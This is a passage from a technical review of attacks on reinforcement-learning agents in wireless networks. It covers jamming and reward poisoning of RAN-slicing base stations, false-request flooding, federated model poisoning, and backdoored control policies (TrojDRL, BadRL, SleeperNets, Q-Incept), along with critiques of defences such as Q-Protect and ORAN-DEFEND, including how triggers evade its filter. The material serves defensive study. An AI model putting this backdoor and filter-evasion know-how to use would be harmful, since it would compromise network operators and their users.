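| 5 | 2,038 / 1,410 | 1,365 / 889 | 1,202 / 1,141 |

The learned attack always caused the largest total loss, but with four blocks it caused only slightly more than random jamming. With one or two blocks, recovery took longer after random jamming than after the learned attack. The myopic attack weakened while still under way because it followed a deterministic rule that the base station learned to work around.

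The way the researchers measured recovery seems to account for most of these figures. They used the average reward over the latest 1,000 slots. When the jamming stops, that average still consists entirely of jammed slots, which take another 1,000 slots to drop out even if the base station recovers at once. If it did, the average would rise in a straight line, and the total loss would be 500 times the largest gap. In the paper's results for 11 blocks, the total loss is between 497 and 520 times the largest gap for all 15 combinations of attack and budget.

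For the learned attack on five blocks, the largest gap was 2.714, which accounts for 1,357 of the 1,410 units lost. The other 53 units are about what the base station normally earns in 17 slots. The paper does not make this calculation, which assumes that the reward was steady near the end of the attack. The result suggests that the attack removed about 90% of the reward while it lasted but did little lasting damage to the Q-table. A recovery time of 2,038 slots may only mean that a small shortfall kept the average just below its target.

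The contrast with the ten-action example may come from how often each agent gets useful feedback. The base station handles requests in nearly every slot, so it can quickly collect new successes, while the radio in the example waits 200 slots for a single success.

### Three ways to protect the base station

*Q-Protect*, the simplest of the defences that Shi and colleagues propose, stops updating the table when the running average of the reward has dropped by 10%. They argue that an attacker cannot get around this defence because the attacker cannot force the base station to update, but an attacker could keep the drop below 10% or do its damage before the average reacts. If the average covers 1,000 slots, a jammer that removes 90% of the reward has about 111 slots before learning stops, far more than the seven that were enough in the ten-action example.

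Randomising the base station's decisions makes them harder for the attacker to learn. *RandomOpt* picks at random among the actions tied for the best rating in the table, and *RandomTop* picks among all actions with at least half the best rating. A third defence, *MisNACK*, misleads the attacker about the attack's success. A user's device sends its failure message on a block that the jammer has not hit, where the attacker is not listening. If the jammer has hit all of the device's blocks, the device sends several messages so that the attacker overestimates the damage.

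Each of these defences shortened recovery when used alone against an attacker that jammed three or more of the 11 blocks. They made little difference when it jammed one block, and both kinds of randomisation lengthened recovery when it jammed two. Randomisation still reduced the loss of reward in most cases.

The researchers also combined Q-Protect, RandomTop and MisNACK. For a smaller base station with five blocks, the results were:

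| Blocks jammed, of five | Defence | Recovery time | Largest gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 990 | 0.476 | 253 |
| 1 | Combined | 986 | 0.536 | 267 |
| 2 | None | 1,100 | 0.799 | 418 |
| 2 | Combined | 918 | 0.679 | 321 |

The combination reduced the total loss by 23% with two jammed blocks but increased it by 5% with one, so the paper's general claim that the combination improves performance is too strong.

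When there is no attack, RandomOpt does not reduce performance if the table is accurate, since it chooses only among equally good actions. RandomTop can reduce it considerably. If the four best actions have ratings of 10, 9, 6 and 4, it picks among the first three and gets 8.33 on average, 17% less than the best. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this loss but give no figure for it. Q-Protect does not reduce performance while the reward holds up, but an ordinary change in traffic could trigger it and stop the base station from adapting. MisNACK has an effect only when a transmission fails, but repeated messages after ordinary failures would take up some capacity.

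### When one failure counts for twenty slots

In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) tested a similar attack on a deep reinforcement learning agent. Their base station uses a double deep Q-network, which chooses the next action with one network and rates it with another. The base station serves a broadband slice that needs five blocks, a low-latency slice that needs three and a sensor slice that needs one. The jammer can hit five blocks, so it can jam either the broadband slice alone or both of the other slices.

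The jammer prefers to attack the two smaller slices because together they send more requests than broadband. Broadband sends a request in 60% of slots, the low-latency slice in 40% and the sensor slice in 30%, so blocking the two smaller slices causes 0.7 failures per slot on average, compared with 0.6 for blocking broadband. The trained jammer attacked the smaller slices and caused frequent violations of their *service-level agreements*, the operator's promises about data rate and the share of requests served, while broadband suffered little.

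These agreements also prolong the effect of a failure. The operator must serve 95% of the low-latency slice's requests over the latest 20 slots. The slice makes about eight requests in that time, so a single failure lowers the share to 87.5% and keeps the agreement broken until the failure is 20 slots old. The failed request has a weight of only 0.4, but the base station loses 2 units in every slot with a broken agreement, or up to 40 units in total.

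This loss would occur even with a perfect policy. It can also corrupt learning, because the penalties arrive after later actions that did not cause the failure. The agent's input contains the available blocks, the current requests and their weights, but no record of recent failures, so the network cannot link a penalty to the earlier failure that caused it.

After the jamming ended, the broadband slice recovered faster than the other two. As the agent kept learning, its reward returned towards normal without a special defence. The right policy was probably easy to relearn, though, because the three slices need nine blocks in total and the base station has 11, so it can always serve every request. Relearning could take longer where requests compete for blocks.

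### Flooding with false requests

A base station under a jamming attack can detect a drop in its reward, but an attacker that sends false slice requests can make the reward rise. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing*, Shi and Sagduyu (2021) simulated a base station with three real users and an attacker that sends requests at the same rate as each real user. The false requests claim the highest priority, and the base station receives their weight as reward when it serves them.

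The attacker must choose how many blocks to request. The base station may reject a large request if too few blocks are free, but a small request leaves blocks for real users. The attacker uses Q-learning to choose the request size based on the number of free blocks. The table gives the rewards over the last 1,000 slots of a 10,000-slot attack.

| False requests | Total reward | Reward from real requests |
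|---|---|---|
| None | 1,783 | 1,783 |
| Random size | 1,905 | 1,630 |
| Always one block | 2,769 | 614 |
| Size chosen by Q-learning | 2,593 | 523 |

Under the learned attack, the total reward rose by 45% while the part from real requests fell by 71%, so Q-Protect would never have reacted. Smaller floods did less harm. With one false request every ten slots, the reward from real requests was still 1,587. Checking for suspiciously high priorities would not be enough either, because Shi and Sagduyu found that an attacker could vary its weights and still do considerable damage.

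Planning ahead made the base station more vulnerable. Without an attack, the Q-learning scheduler, which takes future rewards into account, earned a reward of 1,786, compared with 1,422 for a myopic scheduler that maximised only the current reward. During the flood, the myopic scheduler earned more from real requests, 653 compared with 523. The Q-learning scheduler tended to refuse real requests of modest weight because it had learned that more valuable ones were likely to follow. It might keep doing so after the flood, holding blocks free for requests that no longer come, but the measurements don't cover that period.

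### Choosing which rewards to corrupt

An attacker that can edit rewards directly has to change some rewards more than others. In the ten-action example, subtracting 0.3 from every reward would still leave the best action ahead of its rival, by 0.7 to 0.2.

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *When Critics Disagree*, time the changes by the victim's uncertainty. The victim is a secondary user that sets its power and controls a reflecting panel to maximise its data rate. It uses *soft actor-critic*, a method with two critics that each estimate the value of an action. The attacker calculates the gap between them,

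g = | Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a) |

and considers a step suitable if g is larger than three quarters of the latest 200 gaps. It then subtracts a fixed amount from the reward in a random share of the suitable steps. A large gap suggests that the agent knows little about the situation, so a false reward can have more influence there.

If the attacker strikes in half of the suitable steps, it alters about one reward in eight. In simulation, this lowered the data rate more than a periodic attack on every second reward did, although the strength of the periodic changes varied. It also did more harm than an attack timed by the agent's exploration, which could be used less often as exploration declined. But the attacker must read both critics and alter the reward before the agent stores it, and a distant jammer can do neither.

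Filtering can remove the crudest changes to the reward. The attacker in Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, reverses the sign of the reward or scales it down whenever the agent is doing well. The defence limits every reward to a fixed range and discards it if it lies more than a set number of standard deviations from the average of recently accepted rewards. This average moves over time, so the filter can follow gradual changes. In simulation, it kept the data rate higher and steadier when the attacker reversed signs.

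The filter could miss smaller changes to the reward. Suppose normal rewards average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the filter accepts rewards within two standard deviations of the average, between 1.1 and 1.9. It would reject a reversed reward of −1.5 but accept one that the attacker has scaled down from 1.5 to 1.2. If a real change in radio conditions suddenly lowered the normal reward to 0.8, the filter would also reject the new rewards, and its average would never adjust to them.

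The method suits the 16-channel radio even less. A radio that succeeds in 95% of slots has an average reward of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The same filter would reject every reward below about 0.03, including every −1, which would protect the radio from false failures but also prevent it from learning from real ones.

### Poisoned updates from fellow agents

In federated learning, the damage can spread to agents that the attacker never touches. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks*, simulate 20 small base stations whose deep Q-networks decide when to sleep to save energy. A larger base station averages the weights of the 20 networks and sends the result back:

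θ_shared = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ₂₀) / 20

Three of the 20 base stations are malicious. The simplest attack makes positive rewards negative in their stored experience, changing about 5% of the records. In a second attack, a generative network produces false weights that resemble those from honest stations. A third attack trains the malicious stations' networks to predict the negative of the long-term reward, so their top-rated action is the worst one. This third attack also adds a penalty for moving far from the shared weights, which makes the false update harder to spot.

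| Attack | Loss of throughput | Loss of energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed rewards | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Generated weights | 36.5% | 28.7% |
| Reversed training | 69.3% | 79.5% |

False weights sent by malicious base stations enter the average directly, whereas honest records limit the effect of a few false rewards. Every base station starts its next round from the poisoned average, so the honest stations would still have to unlearn it if the malicious ones left.

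A common defence called Krum keeps only the network closest to all the others. It hardly helped against the generated weights, and under reversed training it restored at most 74.6% of normal throughput. Base stations with different traffic learn different weights, so an unusual network is not necessarily malicious.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a defence at each base station. The station keeps its own network separate from a copy of the shared one and compares the action probabilities the two produce on local data. It learns from the shared copy only if the probabilities are close. The defence restored throughput to 95.3% of normal under the generated weights and to almost normal under reversed training. It could also slow adaptation. If other stations meet a new traffic pattern first, the shared network may differ because it has learned that pattern, and the station would ignore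 it.

Attackers can also adapt to the server's method of combining updates. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests an attack that assumes the server takes a median or a trimmed average, and shifts each part of the attacker's update to distort the result. *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (2025) describes an attacker that overhears honest updates by radio and forges statistically similar ones, although its victims share a language model rather than a control policy. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) reports resistance to poisoned data even when a large proportion of participants are malicious. However, that system detects signals rather than choosing actions, so its result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

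### Whether to stop learning

Freezing a policy protects it from false rewards but also keeps it from adapting to real changes. Q-Protect stops learning when the reward falls, which is right if a jammer caused the drop. The adaptive deep Q-network of 2018 starts learning again when the reward falls, which is right if the channels have changed. A test that separates the two causes would help, but the agent has to decide whether to learn while the test is running.

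Freezing is not always best, even when the agent has detected the attack. Suppose a jammer temporarily blocks the better action in the ten-action example. A frozen radio keeps choosing that action and earns nothing until the jamming stops. A learning radio switches after seven slots and then earns 0.5 per slot, but it has to relearn the better action after the attack.

In a 100-slot attack, the learning radio earns about 46 units more than the frozen one, then loses at least 100 during recovery. In a 2,000-slot attack, about ten jammed retries lower its estimate so far that it needs five successes to recover, but it still earns about 1,000 units more during the attack and loses only about 500 afterwards. Freezing is therefore better only in the short attack, but the radio does not know in advance how long an attack will last.

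With a slower learning rate of 0.01, the jammer needs 69 hits instead of seven to make the radio switch, but the radio also takes 69 failures to abandon a channel that has really gone bad. More exploration speeds up recovery but wastes more slots when nobody is attacking. A radio that explores in 20% of slots retries the better action about once in 50 slots instead of once in 200.

The radio could instead save its policy, keep learning during the attack and reload the saved copy afterwards. This avoids slow relearning if the old conditions return. However, the 2020 stop-retrain-attack jammer relied on its victim returning to an old policy, and it needed only 200 slots of retraining before attacking again.

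## Can a ready-made control policy hide a trigger?

Freezing a policy or reloading a saved copy helps only if the policy was sound in the first place. An operator that buys a finished policy usually cannot check what happened during training. A dishonest supplier could have planted a backdoor that makes the policy take an action the attacker chose whenever a trigger appears in its measurements.

### Where a backdoor can enter

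In *ORAN-DEFEND*, published in July 2026, Uddin and colleagues explain that operators buy trained xApps because training a good agent takes far more computing than a single operator can usually sustain. Outside vendors and open repositories supply the finished policies, which may come as sealed programs that the operator can run but cannot inspect or retrain. According to the same paper, Lacava and colleagues showed in 2025 that backdoors are practical on a real Open RAN testbed.

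An operator that trains its own agent still relies on other people's data and software. *BAFFLE* (2022) hides backdoors in shared datasets for *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from stored records. *CS-GBA* (2026) does the same by altering 5% of the records, compared with 10% for BAFFLE in its comparison. The attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) works through the simulator and does not change the rewards. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes attacks that add a backdoor to a single component or to an already trained policy.

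Most of these attacks have two aims. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, and a⁺ the action that the attacker wants. The backdoored policy π⁺ should make

average of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))

as large as possible, while keeping

average of | V(s; π⁺) − V(s; π) |

small in ordinary states, where π is a normally trained policy and V is the expected reward. The second aim is what gets the policy through an acceptance test, because such a test measures the reward under ordinary conditions. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, give an example from the Atari game Breakout. Without the trigger, a backdoored agent lasted 660 game states on average before losing a life, compared with 613 for a normal agent. With the trigger present, the backdoored agent lasted 24 states and the normal one 723.

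After the operator installs the policy, an attacker still has to put the trigger into its live measurements. A malicious xApp with write access to the controller's database could do this, and a nearby transmitter might do so without that access. In the two-player games of *BACKDOORL* (2021), the trigger is legal behavior by the opponent, and a radio's trigger could similarly be a certain sequence of busy channels. But the attacker may not be able to reach every measurement. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) makes this point about robots, where an attacker can place a printed pattern in front of the camera but cannot alter the other sensors.

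### Poisoning during interaction

TrojDRL and BadRL alter the training data while the agent is acting. In TrojDRL, the trigger is a 3×3-pixel patch in a corner of the screen. When the attacker inserts it, the agent receives a reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. A dishonest training service can also override the agent's action, forcing the target action in half of the triggered states and a different one in the rest, so that the agent experiences both rewards. An attacker who controls only the training environment has to wait for the agent to try the target action on its own.

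Both versions worked. Kiourti and colleagues needed to poison only 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%), and the agents took the target action at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present.

*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) reduced the poisoned share to 0.003% by choosing the states more carefully. A wrong move at the start of a Breakout game does no harm, so poisoning that state achieves little. The attacker first uses a simulator to estimate the value of each action, then poisons only the states where the target action would do the most harm. It also computes a separate trigger for each state, chosen so that ordinary training strengthens the backdoor instead of erasing it.

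BadRL requires a simulator, so it is unrealistic for an outsider if the victim trains on a private task. A supplier that trains the policy itself already has a simulator.

### Poisoning stored experience

SleeperNets and Q-Incept edit the record of an episode after it ends and before the agent learns from it. By then the attacker can see how each action turned out, which helps when an action has large delayed effects.

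*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) gives a small example. Action A ends the episode with no reward. Action B earns nothing at first and then 1 in every later step, for a discounted total of 9 if γ = 0.9. The attacker wants the agent to choose A when it sees the trigger.

| Attack | Immediate reward for A / B | Total value of A | Total value of B |
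|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Fixed rewards, as in TrojDRL | +1 / −1 | 1 | 8 |
| SleeperNets | +1 / −9 | 1 | 0 |
| SleeperNets, rewards limited to 0–1 | 1 / 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Q-Incept | 1 / 0 | 10 | 9 |

The fixed rewards are too small to outweigh B's future. SleeperNets, by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, cancels that future by setting the reward in a triggered state to

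r = 1 − γ V(s′) for the target action, and −γ V(s′) for any other

where V(s′) is the reward still to come, which the attacker estimates from the rest of the episode. A further correction to the previous step's reward keeps the change from affecting ordinary states. In six simulated tasks, including driving, games and share trading, the agents took the target action 100% of the time under the trigger and kept at least 96.5% of their normal reward without it. On one driving task, merging onto a highway, TrojDRL reached 57.2% and BadRL 0.2%. However, neither rival could override actions in this comparison, and BadRL had to use a hand-made trigger.

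If natural rewards lie between 0 and 1, a simple range check will catch the −9 reward that SleeperNets inserts. Many training programs already clip rewards to a fixed range, and the fourth row of the table shows that the attack fails when they do.

Q-Incept avoids this problem by changing the recorded action. It looks for steps where the agent's action was much better than average, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target. In the example, the agent actually chose B, but the record shows that it saw the trigger, chose A and received the rewards that B produced. Every reward stays within its natural range.

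Rathbun and colleagues tested three of the attacks with rewards limited in this way. The table gives the probability that the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present.

| Task | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (Atari) | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
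| Merging onto a highway | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Breakout was easy to attack because a player can often stand still without harm. In the highway task, the target action tends to cause a crash that ends the episode, and even poisoning a tenth of all steps did not give the attacker reliable control.

The 16-channel radio described earlier would probably be an easy target by this standard. Its choice of channel does not affect how the channels change, so a bad choice does little harm later, and TrojDRL's fixed rewards of +1 and −1 should be enough. The radio's normal rewards are also +1 and −1, so a range check would not detect the tampering.

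### Searching the policy for a backdoor

Kiourti and colleagues tried methods developed for classifiers. One groups the network's internal responses to its training data, in the hope that triggered examples will form their own group. It failed because there were too few triggered examples. Another, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that makes the network produce one particular output. It found something close to the real trigger when the backdoor had a single target action, but not when the trigger made the agent act at random.

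Later attacks made triggers harder to find. *TooBadRL* (2025) optimises when to insert the trigger, which inputs to alter and what values to give them. It reports success rates above 97% on four control tasks, and its triggers resisted common methods of detection and removal. Retraining does not reliably remove backdoors either, since fine-tuning did not completely remove those in BACKDOORL. The buyer of a sealed xApp cannot retrain it or examine its internal responses.

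### Filtering the measurements

ORAN-DEFEND leaves the policy alone and filters what it receives, extending a method that Bharti and colleagues tested on two Atari games in 2022. Network measurements tend to move together. When a phone's signal weakens, for example, its data rate falls and its error rate rises. A long list of measurements therefore varies mainly along a few directions, and a trigger may point in a different one. The defence has four steps:

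1. The operator runs the xApp in a trusted test cell, collects clean measurements and subtracts their average μ.
2. It arranges the results as the columns of a matrix S and applies *singular value decomposition*, S = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are directions at right angles to one another, in order of how much the clean data vary along them. The operator keeps the first d columns, U_d, which define the *clean subspace*.
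3. For each new input s, the filter computes ŝ = μ + U_d U_dᵀ(s − μ). This *projection* keeps only the part of the input that lies along the chosen directions. The policy receives ŝ instead of s.
4. The filter measures the remainder, ρ = ‖s − ŝ‖, and raises an alert if ρ is above a threshold that 99% of the clean measurements do not exceed.

By design, about 1% of clean inputs will cause a false alert, or about one a second for an xApp that makes a decision every 10 milliseconds.

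Suppose there are only two measurements, with an average of zero, and all clean data lie on the first axis. The filter sets the second number to zero. If the true measurement is (0, 0), three possible triggers have these effects:

| Trigger | What the policy receives | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | (0, 0) | 3 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 4) | (3, 0) | 4 |

The filter removes the first trigger completely. The second passes unchanged and causes no alert, even if clean values never go above 1, because the filter checks only the direction of a change, not whether its size is normal. The third causes an alert, but part of it still reaches the policy and may be enough to activate the backdoor.

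### A trigger placed where the filter works

Uddin and colleagues tested the defence on COLORAN, a public dataset from the Colosseum wireless emulator. Each input contains 160 numbers, from eight measurements taken over 20 time steps. The measurements are the data rate, error rate and modulation setting for both uplink and downlink, plus signal strength and downlink signal-to-noise ratio. The xApp is a deep Q-network with two actions, one that maintains quality of service and one that degrades it. The filter used 2,048 clean inputs and kept 20 directions.

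They then planted backdoors with their own versions of the four attacks. When the trigger was present, the xApp's return (its total discounted reward) fell from slightly above zero to about −4.7. With the filter on, the return recovered fully for all four attacks, and the share of harmful actions fell by at least 99.5%. The remainder ρ also separated triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly.

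However, the researchers had placed the trigger where the filter could remove it, which a real attacker has no reason to do. They started with a realistic change to the measurements, Δ, which lowers the data rate and the modulation setting and raises the error rate. They then removed the part of Δ inside the clean subspace before adding the rest to the input, both when planting the backdoor and when testing the defence. As a result, the policy only learned a trigger outside the clean subspace.

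The four attacks also differ less here than in the original papers. All of them start from the same change to the measurements. The SleeperNets version blends fixed rewards instead of cancelling future ones, and the Q-Incept version adds invented records instead of relabelling real ones. The filter works only on the input, so how an attacker planted the backdoor makes little difference to its performance. Its success against all four attacks is therefore closer to one result than to four independent ones.

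### What happens when the trigger overlaps with normal signals

The paper's own further test used the whole change Δ. It describes each trigger by

η = ‖part of Δ outside the clean subspace‖ / ‖Δ‖

which is 0.8 for the trigger (3, 4) in the example above. The paper calls η an energy fraction, but it is a ratio of lengths, so a trigger with η = 0.8 keeps 0.6 of its length after projection. In general the share that survives is √(1 − η²). The third column below applies this formula to the paper's figures.

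| Attack version | η | Trigger length that survives | Recovery of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |

The filter protected the xApp only when the trigger happened to lie almost entirely outside the clean subspace. For the other three attacks, the alert also worked little better than chance. Some triggered inputs had a smaller remainder than clean ones because the false values followed the normal pattern more closely than real measurements did.

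Uddin and colleagues conclude that η alone predicts recovery. The link makes sense geometrically, but the evidence for it is four data points, each from a separately trained policy. Another table in the paper gives 7.5% instead of 22.1% for SleeperNets in what appears to be the same test.

The mathematical guarantee does not add much confidence. For triggers outside the clean subspace, it limits the loss of reward, apart from sampling error, to

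L / (1 − γ)² × √(variance along the discarded directions)

where L limits how quickly the policy's output can change with its input. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 10,000 L. The smallest discarded variance in the paper is 0.69, which gives a bound of about 8,300 L, while rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to no more than 100. A deep Q-network also switches abruptly from one action to another, so it may have no finite L at all.

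### A test that a constant answer would pass

Full recovery also does not show that the filtered measurements are still useful. In this experiment the right action is always to maintain the service, so a policy that did so regardless of its input would get a perfect score. A real xApp has to choose different actions as conditions change, which requires details that a filter might remove.

One of the paper's comparisons suggests that this matters. The researchers calculated a second subspace from data of which 10% contained triggers. Its average angle from the clean one was about 79 degrees, so projecting onto it should discard most of what the clean projection keeps. The return still recovered by 100% against triggers outside the clean subspace, probably because the policy picks the harmless action whenever the trigger is gone, even if the rest of the input is lost.

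### Eight states or eight episodes?

The paper claims full recovery with very little clean data, but it gives the minimum as eight states in some places and eight episodes in others. Eight states is the more natural reading because the test varied the sample from 8 to 2,048, and the upper figure is a number of states. However, the test supposedly kept 20 directions, and eight states span at most seven after their average is subtracted. Eight episodes of 50 steps would provide 400 states, which could span 20 directions.

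If the sample really was eight states, the alert would be useless because almost every new input would set it off. Projecting the eight states onto all the directions they span reproduces them exactly, so their remainders, and therefore the threshold, would be zero. For these small samples, the paper reports only how well the return recovered. An operator should not rely on eight states and would also need varied traffic in its test cell, because the filter removes any normal pattern that did not occur there.

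### Beyond a flat filter

An autoencoder trained on clean inputs can learn curved patterns and normal ranges, so it can reject a value such as (3, 0) that is too large. When Uddin and colleagues used one on the overlapping triggers, the return recovered by 95% to 100% for all four attacks. A classifier that looked at relations between the measurements separated triggered inputs from clean ones perfectly, but such a classifier needs examples of the trigger to learn from, which an operator facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

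No test used a trigger designed to get past the autoencoder. Rathbun and colleagues point out that defences which remove or detect triggers depend on what the trigger looks like, while attacks such as Q-Incept work with almost any trigger. However, if the trigger is too ordinary, it will appear by chance during acceptance tests and reveal the backdoor. An attacker would therefore look for a plausible but rare combination of measurements, such as a strong signal with an unusual sequence of small dips in the uplink rate.

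## How far do the experiments carry over to real radios?

Researchers have run nearly all the contests between learning jammers and learning radios in simulation. They have to decide when each side can act and which signals it can detect, and these choices can favour one side before any learning starts.

### What the simulations take for granted

In the 16-channel experiment, Wang, Zhong and colleagues divide time into slots, and both sides pick a channel at the start of each slot. Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025) likewise assume that the slots of the user and the learning jammer are "perfectly aligned". Alignment helps the attacker because the interference then covers the whole transmission. A jammer running half a slot late would hit only the second half of the transmission, and error correction might recover the lost data.

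Making both sides choose channels at the same moment helps the defender, probably by more. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the user stays on a channel for 10 milliseconds. The jammer senses the band every millisecond but changes its target only when the user may also move. If the jammer could move as soon as it found the signal, it could interfere for most of the 10 milliseconds. The simulation counts a transmission as failed after a single bad millisecond, so choosing channels unpredictably would hardly help the user.

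The simple repeating channel pattern mostly favours the attacker. It makes the victim's task easy but also makes the victim predictable. Only two of the 16 channels are good at any time, which leaves the victim few ways to escape. Real bands can have more good channels, as in the 2018 recordings from sensor radios, where eight of 16 were reliably good. A radio hopping at random among those eight would avoid a single-channel jammer 87.5% of the time, without learning anything about the jammer.

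Both simulations also favour the attacker by letting the jammer find out whether each transmission succeeded. Zhang and colleagues do this deliberately, to represent the worst case. Their jammer intercepts success and failure messages on a control link. It also sees exactly the same spectrum as the victim's receiver, although a jammer at another location would measure different signal strengths. But the receiver also uses that link to tell the transmitter which channel to use next, and the simulation favours the defender because the jammer neither reads that choice nor jams the link. Encryption could hide the choice but would not prevent a jammer from jamming the link.

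Training the victim until its policy is stable, before the attack begins, helps both sides. The jammer can study a steady pattern, and the victim has already learned a good policy. A jammer present from the start might keep the victim from ever learning one, but the 2020 experiment did not test this.

### How long is 200,000 slots?

Papers usually give training lengths in slots, so readers can't easily tell how long the attacker and defender would have to wait. The table converts several training lengths from the 2020 and 2021 experiments into elapsed time.

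| Training or data collection | Slots | At 1 ms per slot | At 100 ms per slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer in the power-control experiment | 20,000 | 20 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Actor-critic jammer, 16 channels | 200,000 | 200 seconds | 5 hours 33 minutes |
| Victim, 16 channels | 500,000 | 8 minutes | 13 hours 53 minutes |
| Collecting saved models for the rotation defence | 1,450,000 | 24 minutes | 40 hours 17 minutes |

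The channel pattern and the victim's policy both have to stay the same while the jammer listens. A band might well stay stable for 200 seconds, but over five and a half hours people arrive, leave and start using other devices, so what the jammer learned early on may no longer be true by the end. Long undisturbed training therefore favours the attacker, as well as any defence that needs preparation, such as the imitation jammer or the two orthogonal policies.

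Short slots reduce the waiting time but leave less time for computing. With 1-millisecond slots, a radio that learns after every transmission has to choose a channel, send its data, receive the result and update its neural networks within a millisecond, or delay the updates. A simulation can pause its clock while the neural networks train.

### A perturbation has to survive the journey

An attacker inside a network controller can write exact numbers into the victim's input. An attacker with a transmitter has to send its perturbation through the air, where the channel changes it. In a simple model, the victim receives

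y = h_s x + h_a δ + n

where x is the legitimate signal, δ is the attacker's signal and n is noise. The factors h_s and h_a describe how each path changes a signal's strength and phase (the position of the wave within its cycle). The attacker needs to know h_a to make the right perturbation arrive, but it cannot measure h_a directly at the victim's receiver.

If the victim's neural network works on the raw signal and the perturbation is small, a phase error of φ multiplies the intended effect by cos φ. An error of 60 degrees halves the effect, and an error of 90 degrees removes it. With a larger error, the perturbation pushes the network in the opposite direction. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so changing the path length by about 3 centimetres shifts the phase by 90 degrees. An attacker could look for a perturbation that works for many values of h_a, but it would probably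 need more power.

Phase matters less if the agent observes only the energy on each channel. On an idle channel, though, the attacker can only raise the reading. In the earlier linear example, changing all 256 inputs by about 0.059 was enough to flip the agent's choice. If half of those changes were downward and the attacker could make only the upward ones, each would have to be twice as large, about 0.117. The attacker would also have to estimate how much its signal weakens on the way to the agent. An error of 3 decibels would double or halve the energy it adds.

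### Sensing, deciding and transmitting in time

A reactive jammer does not need such precision, but it has to be fast. Its interference reaches the receiver in time only if

sensing time + decision time + start-up time + extra travel time < length of the packet

Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond. If the sender and receiver are close together and the jammer is 3 kilometres away, the sender's signal takes about 10 microseconds to reach the jammer, and the jammer's response takes about another 10 to reach the receiver.

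Hardware studies give figures for the other delays. Nguyen, Sahin and colleagues (2014), in *A Real-Time and Protocol-Aware Reactive Jamming Framework Built on Software-Defined Radios*, tested a jammer on Wi-Fi and WiMAX networks and calculated its reaction time from the number of hardware clock cycles. *VeriFi* (2018), which checks whether devices implement wireless protocols correctly, measured the delay from the start of a packet. Klingler and Dressler, in *Jamming WLAN Data Frames and Acknowledgments using Commodity Hardware* (2019), measured it on ordinary Wi-Fi equipment.

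| Study | What the jammer does before transmitting | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2014 | Detects a rise in energy | Under 1.36 µs |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2014 | Recognises the start of a Wi-Fi packet | 2.64 µs |
| *VeriFi*, 2018 | Detects that a packet is present | 8 µs |
| *VeriFi*, 2018 | Reads part of the packet's header | 37 µs plus decoding time |
| Klingler and Dressler, 2019 | Reads the first bytes of a packet | 50 to 141 µs, depending on the data rate |

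In the version of Wi-Fi that Nguyen and colleagues tested, 20 microseconds pass before the first data arrive, so the two fastest reactions finish with time to spare. But in a test over a cable, their detector recognised a single long preamble (one of the fixed patterns at the start of a packet) only slightly more than half the time, even when the signal was more than 5 decibels above the noise.

Very short packets can escape a slower jammer. Klingler and Dressler's timing formula implies that packets of up to about 87 bytes at the lowest data rate, and 186 bytes at the highest, end before their jammer starts transmitting. *A Survey on Wireless Security* (2015) notes that fading can also weaken a signal enough to hide it from a reactive jammer, and that frequency hopping protects a radio if it hops faster than the jammer reacts.

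The jammers in the table follow fixed rules, so their reaction times do not include running a neural network. *Air Dominance in Sensor Networks* (2013) describes a system that destroys selected packets to protect a sensor network and must react within tens of microseconds. Processing the signal on an attached computer would have added delays too long and irregular for that. A jammer that ran a neural network on such a computer for every packet would have the same problem.

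The 2020 learning jammer avoids this time limit because it chooses its channel before the victim transmits. Prediction helps when transmissions are too short to catch or the jammer cannot watch the whole band. With 1-millisecond slots, even the slowest reaction in the table takes only about a seventh of a slot, so a jammer that could monitor all 16 channels at once could jam nearly every transmission without prediction. The victim's accuracy would be close to zero, below the 14% it had against the learning jammer, and choosing channels at random would not help.

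An attacker can sometimes learn the transmission schedule in advance. Alaimo, Dino and colleagues (2026), in *When the UE Turns Adversary*, studied a 5G network in which the base station tells each phone when and on which frequencies to transmit. A compromised phone passed this information to a jammer, which then had 4 milliseconds to prepare. When changing frequency took about 3 milliseconds, the jammer missed its target because other delays used up the remaining time. When the change took less than 20 microseconds, the jammer was on time. In this laboratory test, the phone and the base station were software radios 1.5 metres apart, with the jammer between them.

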